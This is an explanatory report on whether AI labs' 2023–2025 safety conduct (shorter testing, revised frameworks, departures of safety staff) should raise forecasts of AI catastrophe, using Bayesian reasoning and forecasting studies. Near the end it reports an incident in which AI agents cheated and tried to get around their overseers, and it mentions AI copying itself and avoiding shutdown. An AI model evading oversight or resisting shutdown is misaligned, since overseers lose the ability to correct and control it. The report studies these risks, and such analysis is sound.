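# Was AI lab conduct in 2023–2025 new evidence of catastrophic risk, or already expected?

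## The question and the terms it uses

Between 2023 and 2025, the companies that train the most capable AI systems published safety policies and then loosened some of them, gave testers less time with new models, and lost many of their safety staff. Many researchers think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. They disagree about whether the companies' behaviour should have made them more worried. Some treated it as new evidence and raised their estimates of the danger. Others replied that any careful forecaster had assumed it from the start, so there was nothing to learn from it.

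One news story is enough to show how the two sides differ. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had spent six months on the earlier model GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One current tester called the change "reckless", a remark City AM also quoted in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

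Two readers of that story might each have put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20%. One moves to 25%. The other stays at 20%, having assumed for years that companies in a commercial race would skimp on testing. They accept the same facts, and both may think OpenAI behaved badly, but they had different expectations of AI companies on 10 April.

### Labs, frameworks and testing

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Lab conduct means what these companies do about safety: their commitments, tests, disclosures, release decisions and treatment of safety staff. Racing means giving up safety work or caution to avoid falling behind a competitor. The sources for the Financial Times story alleged racing when they said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

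A safety framework is a lab's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical framework as a set of if-then commitments. OpenAI's, for example, has a "High" threshold for models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. If a model crosses it, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before release. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and proposed such policies in 2023, counted twelve companies that had one. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. For most of the period no American or British law required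 a company to follow its framework, so a lab could rewrite a commitment it found inconvenient.

The testing window is the time that staff or outside evaluators have to test a model before release. Its length depends on which version of the model one counts from. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that outside testers had access to various snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its release in May 2024. A snapshot is an unfinished version and may differ from the product that customers get. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI's testing of unfinished versions as bad practice, and the company replied that these versions were nearly identical to the final ones. "Days" and "months" could both be accurate for the same release, the first counted from the last version and the second from the earliest.

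Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In the arguments this report examines, it is the usual cause of a permanent loss of human control. People can also cause a disaster by misusing a system that works as designed, and most safety frameworks mainly address this misuse. In METR's table of the threats each framework covers, only the entries for Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control under those names, though several others cover related dangers such as AI that automates AI research. A lab can therefore weaken its framework in a way that greatly affects the risk from bioweapons but hardly affects the risk of losing control.

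### Why catastrophe estimates are hard to compare

A catastrophe estimate, or "p(doom)" in the field's slang, is the probability a person assigns to advanced AI causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The number means little without a specific outcome and date, and people often omit one or both.

Three estimates reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, gives 10–20% for AI causing extinction, with no date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives 25% for things going "really, really badly", which might include outcomes that most of humanity survives. Amodei's number is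 the largest, but Hubinger may well be the most worried. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% over the decade from 2026 would compound to about 54% by 2100. Few people expect the risk to stay constant, but the calculation shows how much an estimate can depend on the period it covers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10% to 99.9% for named experts and warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

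Wording matters even when the questions look alike. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey in which AI researchers answered differently worded questions:

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
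| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so the probability in the second row should be no higher than that in the first, but its median is twice as high. The groups who saw each question were not identical, but the gap suggests that the phrase "inability to control" brought to mind a danger that the broader wording left vague. The same paper cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

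Estimates also depend on who is asked. An audience at a Harvard event was asked almost the same question as in the table's first row, and its median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives several likely reasons: the audience had chosen to come, the organisers had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", respondents picked from ranges, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between. In March 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at only 5%, with about 3 points of that from AI, according to the updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). But their question excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

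Showing that lab conduct changed someone's mind requires two estimates for the same outcome and date, from the same person or at least the same kind of people. The survey of researchers comes close to this for 2022 to 2023. The medians for its first two questions were 5% and 10% in both years. However, the comparison ends in October 2023, before most of the conduct in dispute.

### The events

Most of the disputed events took place at OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* covers the earlier ones. It is a May 2024 thread on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and its author added news as it came in. The newsletter Obsolete covered the later departures in *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* and *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) covered the April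 2025 revision.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI promises 20% of the computing power it has secured to date to Superalignment, its team for controlling AI smarter than people | *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework | *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board removes the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns five days later | *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* |
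| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks | *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of Superalignment, resign, and OpenAI disbands the team | *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* |
| May 2024 | The journalist Kelsey Piper reveals that OpenAI staff who leave must sign a restrictive exit agreement or lose equity | *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* |
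| August 2024 | John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, leaves for Anthropic | *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns and OpenAI disbands its AGI readiness team | *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, leaves | *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* |
| April 2025 | The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has cut testing windows to days | *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* |
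| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its safety framework and no longer treats mass manipulation as a critical risk | Goldman and Kahn |

### Bad, surprising, or a reason to worry more

People arguing about these events often conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether the conduct was bad, whether it was surprising, and whether it changes the probability of catastrophe.

The shorter testing window was bad conduct if the tester who called it reckless was right, but it need not have surprised anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters that no law requires the companies to tell the public what their models can do, and that "they're all in a rush". Both conditions were obvious well before 2025. Anyone reasoning from them would have expected testing to shrink, and could condemn the company without changing their estimate of catastrophic risk.

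Surprising events with little bearing on catastrophic risk are just as easy to find. Much of the LessWrong thread is about why Sutskever announced his departure when he did. One commenter suspected a six-month notice period, another counted 180 days from the board's vote, and a third speculated that OpenAI had used the launch of GPT-4o to draw attention away from the news. Even if the date was odd, it would have almost no bearing on whether AI ends in disaster.

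OpenAI's exit agreements are a harder case. They surprised even close observers, and Altman said he had not known that the exit documents threatened to cancel equity. Their direct effect on the safety of any AI model was slight, and OpenAI said within days that it would not take equity from people who refused to sign. Whether they should change an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on what one infers about the people in charge, and on what former employees might have told the public had they felt free to talk.

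The same act can also be evidence of either more or less risk. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers innocent reasons for OpenAI to close its Superalignment team. Perhaps the company had worked out how to make very intelligent systems safe, or had realised that it would never build one able to threaten the world. The article rejects both explanations, but if either were true, the closure would be a reason to worry less, and it would have looked much the same from the outside.

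### The positions

Those who see new evidence mainly argue that labs made specific promises, many people gave those promises some weight, and the labs then fell short. The Lawfare article adds that the departures of Leike, Kokotajlo and their colleague Cullen O'Keefe from OpenAI were "alarm bells" in their own right, because outsiders could not see what the three had seen. They said that AI could be deadly, and OpenAI was perhaps the best place in the world to do something about it. If they meant what they said, they would leave only if they had concluded that the company no longer supported that work. Kokotajlo said he had joined "with substantial hope" and lost trust gradually.

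A later example is *Have we already lost*, a post from early 2026. Its author had co-written the blog post that set out the original vision for safety frameworks, under which labs would stop development if their tests found dangerous capabilities, and so was well placed to judge. This person had become more pessimistic, partly because voluntary commitments now seemed unlikely to hold. The post also cites faster AI progress, disappointing technical research and American politics, so lab conduct explains only part of the change.

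The opposing view is that the conduct was "priced in", meaning that people expected it and their estimates already reflected it. People worried about racing long before the events in the table. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, observed in 2023 that those worried about AI had long feared "race dynamics" by the time Microsoft's chief executive announced that the race had begun. If a forecaster who estimated 20% had already assumed that labs would put products ahead of caution, then raising the estimate when they do so counts the same fact twice.

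In the LessWrong thread, one commenter wrote that the resignations did not worsen their p(doom) in the obvious way, because OpenAI's alignment researchers had already been powerless to change the company's direction. Another asked how anyone could have been sure of that beforehand, and called the resignations "a significant negative update". In reply, the first commenter cited OpenAI's eager commercialisation, the board fight of November 2023, the company's plans for a vast expansion of chip production, and the approach that Superalignment had taken. They also admitted to a brief spell of tentative optimism in 2023. So this commenter had learned from lab conduct, but had done so before May 2024. Saying that the resignations taught you nothing is a much weaker claim than saying that nothing from 2023 to 2025 did, but people who make the first claim can easily sound as if they are making the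 second.

A middle view is that the kind of conduct was predictable but its degree or timing was not. A third commenter in the same thread denied that OpenAI's drift away from safety had been "predestined", arguing that the company contained rival factions, that Superalignment existed partly because one of them wanted it, and that things could have gone quite differently if the board fight had ended another way. A forecaster who gave labs a 70% chance of weakening their commitments within ten years still learns something when they do it, and learns more if it takes them only two. In *OpenAI #13*, written in April 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's early decisions about when to release models had been "amazingly great" and that its recent ones were not. Anyone who had come to share that good opinion would have had to revise their view more than someone who expected carelessness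 from the start. A commenter on the post also distinguished between kinds of bad conduct, arguing that outmanoeuvring a board or lobbying against regulation might pass as hard-nosed strategy, but that threatening one's own employees' pay was stronger evidence of character.

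## How much an expected event should change a forecast

Anyone who says that lab conduct was priced in is making a claim about probabilities, and there is a way to check whether the claim is consistent. The test is conservation of expected evidence: today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after seeing the evidence, weighting each by the chance of ending up there. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), an essay by one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

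P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

P(H|E) means the probability of H if E turns out to be true.

Yudkowsky's opening example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in a 1631 book. The courts took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, but also a virtuous one, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. Under the formula, if a wicked life makes guilt more probable, a virtuous life must make it less probable. Similarly, anyone who counts a weakened safety policy as a sign of danger has to count an intact one as at least slightly reassuring, and can't dismiss it as public relations.

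Someone who is nearly sure an event will happen will change their forecast of catastrophic risk only a little if it does, but a lot if it doesn't.

### A worked example

Suppose that an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 25% likely if frontier labs race and 10% likely if they do not. (These numbers are invented, and real forecasters would disagree about both.) Two forecasters accept them but have different expectations of the labs. The cynic is 80% sure that labs will race, while the optimist puts it at 40%. Their catastrophe estimates follow:

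- Cynic: 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 10% = 22%
- Optimist: 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 10% = 16%

If it becomes certain that labs are racing, both forecasters should move to 25%, a rise of 3 percentage points for the cynic and 9 for the optimist. The same news changes their forecasts by different amounts, even though they agree about the facts and about how dangerous racing is.

The cynic is right that the 22% forecast mostly accounted for racing, but it also included a one-in-five chance that labs would behave better. Seeing labs race should therefore change the forecast somewhat, unless the forecaster had been certain they would.

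If labs had not raced, both forecasters should have lowered their forecasts to 10%, a fall of 12 points for the cynic and 6 for the optimist. For the cynic, an 80% chance of rising 3 points balances a 20% chance of falling 12. So a person who claims their forecast already accounted for bad conduct should have become much less worried if the conduct had been good. If their worry would have barely changed, they never thought racing mattered to the outcome, which is different from having expected it.

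The difference between 3 points and 9 comes entirely from how likely each forecaster had thought racing was. Few people wrote that probability down in advance, and memory is a poor substitute because of hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they tend to overstate how likely they had thought it was.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

In practice, forecasters can't be certain that labs are racing. They read that testers had days instead of months, or that a safety team has closed, and each report could have another explanation. The strength of such evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

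If a short testing window is three times as likely from a racing lab as from one that is not racing, seeing a short window triples the odds that the lab is racing. The cynic's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become 12 to 1, or about 92%, and the cynic's catastrophe estimate rises from 22% to about 24%. The optimist's 40% is odds of 2 to 3, which become 6 to 3, or about 67%, and the optimist's catastrophe estimate rises from 16% to 20%.

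How much a long testing window would have changed a forecast depends on the actual probabilities of short testing, not just their ratio. Suppose racing labs cut testing short 60% of the time and other labs 20% of the time. A long window is then half as likely from a racing lab (40%) as from another lab (80%), so both forecasters should become a little less worried if they see one.

| | Cynic | Optimist |
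|---|---|---|
| Probability that labs race | 80% | 40% |
| Catastrophe estimate at the start | 22% | 16% |
| After a report of short testing | 24% | 20% |
| After a report of long testing | 20% | 14% |
| Once racing is certain | 25% | 25% |
| Once it is certain that labs do not race | 10% | 10% |

The likelihood ratio does not depend on how bad the conduct was. If automation had made OpenAI's tests faster, as the company said, then labs that are not racing would shorten their tests too, and the ratio might be 1.5 instead of 3. The optimist's forecast would then rise to only 17.5%. At a ratio of 1, neither forecaster should change their forecast, however reckless they think the company was.

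### Reports that share a cause

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together, but it's easy to count the same evidence more than once. The Decoder and City AM both reported on the Financial Times story about OpenAI's testing. An optimist who read all three articles and multiplied by three each time would go from odds of 2 to 3 to odds of 18 to 1, which means 95% confidence that the labs were racing and a catastrophe estimate of about 24%. The estimate should stay at 20%, because once the Financial Times had published its story, other outlets would have repeated it whether or not the labs were racing. The repeats therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

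The mistake is harder to spot when the reports describe different events. Suppose a company's managers bring a release date forward. Testers get less time, a safety researcher resigns in protest, and the document describing the tests comes out late. All three events follow from one decision, so anyone who already knows about the decision should expect them, though a reader could easily count them as three signs of racing. The reader needs to work out a separate ratio for each new report, given everything they already knew. Similar cuts to testing time at a different lab, whose managers had decided separately, would be closer to independent evidence.

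The departures from OpenAI in 2024 raise the same difficulty. People worried about safety had lost the fight over the company's leadership in November 2023, so some of them were likely to leave whatever the company did next. A forecaster who had already raised their estimate of catastrophic risk because of that fight should therefore have raised it less after the resignations than someone who had ignored the fight. The LessWrong commenter who had lost hope in OpenAI before its Superalignment leaders resigned was roughly in the first forecaster's position.

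There is also a limit to how far evidence of racing can raise a forecast. In the worked example, that limit is 25%, however much evidence accumulates. A forecaster who goes from 22% to 40% after a year of bad news must have changed their mind about something besides whether labs race.

### Predictable directions and unpredictable averages

Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in a May 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that whenever a company released an impressive model, many people started to worry. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected AI to keep improving, they should have been worried already.

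Carlsmith also points out that a rational person can sometimes predict which way their own view will move, although the rule is often misread as ruling this out. In his example, someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election is about to open the newspaper. They should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. They still have no reason to change their forecast beforehand, because the likely small rise (to 100%) balances the unlikely collapse (to 0%). The rule requires only that the average change, weighted by probability, be zero.

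People should usually expect their views to move towards whatever they now think is true. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is improbable should generally expect to grow calmer as evidence comes in, so a steady increase in worry suggests a mistake in their reasoning. Carlsmith gives one exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your current probability of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, which would raise your estimate to 10%. Your estimate will therefore probably rise, even though you will probably survive.

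Someone who is cynical about AI labs is in a similar position. They can rationally expect, with 80% probability, that their estimate of catastrophic risk will rise from 22% to 25%.

In the river case, though, the increase is only 2 points. The missing sign doesn't justify a passenger raising their estimate from 8% to 50%, since its absence gives no information about the size of the waterfall. Either they have learned something else or their original 8% was wrong.

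The example also assumes that nobody can hear how big the waterfall is until the boat is close. Carlsmith thinks some AI risks may be like that, with everything looking fine until shortly before disaster. But he objects when people use this idea to dismiss good news and stay pessimistic. In 2018 he overheard someone reason as Spee's courts did, saying roughly, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort."

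### A limit on how much worry one can expect

The rule implies that nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability will one day be x times as high. Suppose someone's probability is 10%, and they think it 60% likely that it will later be 20%. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, their average future estimate would be 12%, which is more than 10%. They can give a doubling at most a 50% chance and a tenfold increase at most a 10% chance.

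The optimist in the worked example passes this test. Their forecast rose from 16% to 25%, a factor of about 1.6, so they could have given racing at most a 64% chance beforehand, and they gave it 40%.

Inconsistency is easiest to show in very low estimates. Carlsmith uses the example of philosopher David Thorstad's risk estimate of one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that they will ever see evidence that raises it above 0.2%. They would be inconsistent if they also thought that impressive new models were likely and suspected that those models would make them feel "at least 1 percent-ish" about the risk. The limit also applies to extreme pessimists. Anyone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

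Carlsmith failed his own test when he revised his forecast. In a 2021 report that broke the risk into six premises, he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. Under the limit, he should have given such a change less than a 50% chance beforehand, and he was not sure he had enough new evidence to justify it. He also found a problem he could have spotted without new evidence. He had put the chance of building the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070 at 65%, so an overall risk of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would justify.

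His advice in such cases is to say "oops" and move to the better number, because staying close to an old estimate for consistency preserves the mistake. This complicates the argument about lab conduct, because some people who became much more pessimistic between 2023 and 2025 may have been correcting risk estimates that were always too low. They could be right to do so, but the conduct would then have prompted the change without being evidence for it.

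Carlsmith is also wary of taking anyone's numbers too literally. He says that on some days he can't see how things will go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe sounds oddly specific. Grace suggested that people can keep only some of the relevant considerations in mind at once, so their answers vary with which ones come up. With swings like these, a rise of 3 points, justified or not, could easily go unnoticed.

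### When the head knew and the gut did not

Much of Carlsmith's essay is about people who accept a prediction intellectually and are still shaken when it comes true. In his example, you are 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". You would put the chance of doom at 50% if you saw such a model and at 10% otherwise, so your estimate today should be 42%. But from a distance it is hard to feel how frightened you would be, so you guess 20% for the scary case and arrive at 18% overall. You would then happily agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if doom happens, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, you have to sell the ticket for $30 even though it is now worth $50 to you.

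He caught himself doing something similar in April 2023, when researchers published a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. Looking at the picture in the paper, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. Yet a year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see such a thing, and a friend had predicted it to him.

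The later, stronger feeling isn't always the right one. Carlsmith points out that a person with a phobia of flying will feel on the plane that a crash is likely, and should not raise their estimate in advance to match. On AI, though, he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats a future self as one possible adviser. If you defer to that adviser completely, you should believe now what you expect to believe later, except where your later self will have lost information. The nervous flyer has learned nothing new about the plane, while someone reading about a scandal at a lab may have learned a good deal but may also be overlooking evidence they weighed more calmly a month before.

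A recent case shows how hard it is to separate a gut reaction from a real surprise. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents cheated and tried to get around their overseers. The incident became public through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writer, who works for an AI safety organisation, had put the chance of doom at 5–15%, mostly by feel. They had found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022, but "it didn't feel that real". After the incident, they thought a serious loss of control was the default outcome unless society responded, although they still thought a change of course was more likely than not.

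The author mainly describes a gut reaction. They write that much of this was already obvious to other people in the field, and that the vividness of the incident removed a belief that had been protecting the author emotionally. That is very close to what Carlsmith describes. But the author had also scoffed at the idea of an AI deciding to escape during a laboratory evaluation, so on that point the incident contradicted something they believed. They had long distrusted AI companies, too, but OpenAI's conduct was still worse than they expected, and they were amazed by how little it seemed to know or care about what was going on. The post describes all three reactions but gives no new probability, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

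### What forecasters thought would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which near-term events would move estimates of AI risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) began with interviews of 21 experts and 3 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate short-term predictions). The interviewers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, by 2100. They then asked for events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a great deal. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and 8 superforecasters rated how informative these were. Eleven experts also rated small random selections from a shortlist.

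The measure was "value of information", meaning how much a person expects the answer to a question to move their estimate. A question scores low if it asks about a dramatic but almost impossible event, or about a likely event that wouldn't change the estimate. In an example from a Forecasting Research Institute data page, an imaginary forecaster, Eve, puts the chance of AI doom at 3% and of a deadly cyberattack at 15%. She would stay at 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the cyberattack question has zero value of information for her.

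McCaslin and colleagues expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is what someone would learn by finding out whether AI will cause extinction. Even important questions score low on this scale. Finding out for certain whether labs race would score about 2.3% for the cynic in the worked example and about 4.5% for the optimist, even though racing makes catastrophe two and a half times as likely.

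Of the questions that forecasters rated at length, the one about an "AI arms race" was the closest to racing. An arms race would count as having happened by 2030 if the U.S. and Chinese governments both spent heavily on AI, the two countries collaborated much less on research, and they were roughly equal economically. It would also count if private investment was very high and no technology company was dominant. Superforecasters thought an arms race was 39% likely and the experts 38%. On average, its happening would have multiplied the superforecasters' risk estimates by 1.0 and the experts' by 1.1.

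That result reflects their view that this event, as worded, had little to do with extinction. It doesn't show that they had already accounted for racing, since a person who gives an event a 39% chance could still be quite surprised by it. The wording covers money and market structure but not whether anyone gave up safety work to keep pace, so we can learn little from the answers about racing in the sense that matters here.

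Two other questions were directly about lab conduct:

- One asked whether, by 2030, the people building the most powerful AI would be ignoring those worried about existential risk. Possible signs included a top-three lab with less than 5% of its research staff working on relevant safety topics.
- Another, for 2050, asked whether fewer than 30% of researchers at one or more leading labs would agree that they would never train a certain type of AI system without safeguards. It also had a condition about the price of computing power.

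Neither question made the shortlist, so the study has no careful estimate of how much such news would change anyone's forecast. Their absence isn't strong evidence that lab conduct is uninformative. Superforecasters spent about a minute on each question in the first round, and for the 2030 questions that reached the longer survey, their quick ratings had almost no correlation with their later ones. Every forecaster gave a question about AI revenue a value of zero in the first round, yet it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the next. Colleagues who knew the experts' views well stood in for them in the first round, but represented those views poorly.

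The experts expected to change their estimates much more if spending on computing for AI was very high, specialists agreed that most useful systems would be dangerous, and politicians paid little attention. On average, they expected this combination to multiply their estimates by 4.2. However, only five of them answered this question, and it doesn't separate the effect of political neglect from the effect of the problem being technically hard.

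Public forecasting sites provide even less evidence of what forecasters expected of the labs in 2023. McCaslin and colleagues found 47 questions about AI alignment on them, and only one was about how AI developers regarded alignment work.

#### Testing for double counting

The study also gives a rough idea of how much double counting can inflate a forecast. The researchers took four of the questions that superforecasters had found most informative, each about a possible event. Taken one at a time, the events multiplied the average superforecaster's risk estimate by about 13 (AI systems locking many people out of voting, money or other basic services), 2 (pathogens able to cause extinction becoming feasible), 23 (AI causing over a million deaths without an effective response) and 2.4 (developers having to shut down a power-seeking system). Multiplying all four factors gives roughly 1,400,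 which would turn the starting estimate of 0.25% into a probability of more than 350%. When seven of the superforecasters considered all four events happening together, the combined factor was 10.7.

Overlap between the events explains only part of that gap. Individuals with extreme answers strongly affected the separate averages. One forecaster, for instance, thought the lockout scenario only 0.5% likely but would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those answers are consistent, because an event can justify a hundredfold rise only if its probability is 1% or less. The joint survey also took place months later, used a different method of averaging and began from a higher estimate of 0.94%. Still, the impossible total shows the danger of keeping a running list of bad news about AI companies and adding the full weight of each item.

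Even these forecasters found the arithmetic difficult. Many at first broke the rule by giving answers that implied extinction together with some other event was more likely than extinction alone, and the survey software had to prompt them to revise. So if someone says they had already accounted for a lab's behaviour but never wrote down any numbers, there is good reason to doubt that they did so exactly.

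#### A debate that hardly moved

The institute's other study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read background material, argued, and looked for "cruxes", meaning events by 2030 that would most change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not what had moved them.

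According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides by about 5%, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The concerned group's other leading cruxes were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. Lab conduct is not among the leading topics in the summary, though the two sides disagreed about how well society would respond to the dangers.

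It makes sense that lab conduct would do little to persuade the sceptics, since many of them doubted that AI would develop deadly goals, or that it could kill everyone if it did. Careless testing adds little risk if the AI being tested isn't very dangerous. Lab conduct could matter more to the concerned group, but the study did not measure how much.

The researchers also explain why they should not have expected to find a single question that would settle the argument. Conservation of expected evidence applies to two people as well as to one, so if both sides could foresee that some event would bring their views together, they would already disagree less.

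They also found that, for both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. A colleague's change of mind is useful evidence if the colleague knows something you don't. But if you and ten colleagues have all read about the same resignation, treating their reactions as ten more reasons to worry counts the same evidence repeatedly.

### When a foreseen event should still change an estimate

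A forecaster who expected labs to race can still have good reasons to move by more than the cynic's 3 points. One is that the racing was worse than expected. The 25% in the worked example is an average over many kinds of racing. Suppose the cynic thinks mild racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and severe racing 35%, and that mild racing is twice as likely. The average is still 25%. If the racing turns out to be severe, the cynic should go from 22% to 35%, even though they predicted that labs would race.

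If the corner-cutting turns out to be mild, the cynic should lower their forecast from 22% to 20%. People who always said that companies would cut corners may therefore need to judge the companies somewhat more favorably if the corner-cutting was less serious than they had assumed.

Timing can matter in a similar way. If the risk was the same each year, the forecaster who gave labs a 70% chance of weakening their commitments within ten years gave them only about a 21% chance of doing so in the first two. If it does happen that early, commercial pressure is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and there may be less time to make safety research work before AI becomes much more powerful. How much this should raise an estimate of catastrophe depends on the period the estimate covers. Someone who now expects the same danger sooner might reasonably raise their estimate for catastrophe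 by 2035 a lot and their estimate for catastrophe by 2100 hardly at all.

Finally, the forecaster might change their view of what racing leads to. The cynic may have assumed that a lab in a hurry would drop only duplicate checks, then discover that it was dropping the tests most likely to catch a misaligned system. If that raises their estimate of the risk under racing from 25% to 35%, and racing is now certain, their overall estimate should rise by 13 percentage points, with three coming from confirming that labs race and ten from learning how dangerous racing is. The estimated risk under racing could instead fall if hurried labs proved good at finding and fixing problems after release. Either change requires evidence about the consequences of racing, not just another report that a lab is in a hurry.

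## What was on record before 2023, and how memory distorts it

Texts from before 2023 are better evidence of whether people expected the labs to behave as they did than what people say now. People now know what the labs did, and psychologists have spent fifty years studying how knowing an outcome distorts people's accounts of what they used to think. The earlier texts were written without that knowledge. However, most of them contain worries, premises and plans, and very few contain forecasts.

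### What knowing the outcome does

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that began this research, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reports three experiments with Israeli students. In the first, students read short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about. One described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Some students weren't told the outcome. The rest were each told that one of the four had happened, so most of them were told something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the description.

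In all 24 comparisons that Fischhoff ran, people who read that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than people who saw no ending. In one set, with about 20 students per group, those who saw no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. False endings also raised the estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who saw no ending. Across all the comparisons, the average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds of an outcome roughly doubled.

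The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the description said British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Similarly, when someone rereads an old document about AI, a line about competition that looked like a formality in 2018 can look like the main point because they know that OpenAI later cut its testing time.

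Raising a probability after the event is sometimes justified. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four identical wars, two won by the Gurkhas, and then hears of another Gurkha victory. The judge should now think Gurkha victories more likely than before. In the same way, someone who watched the labs from 2023 to 2025 may have learned that companies in their position tend to race, but would be mistaken to believe they already knew it in 2022.

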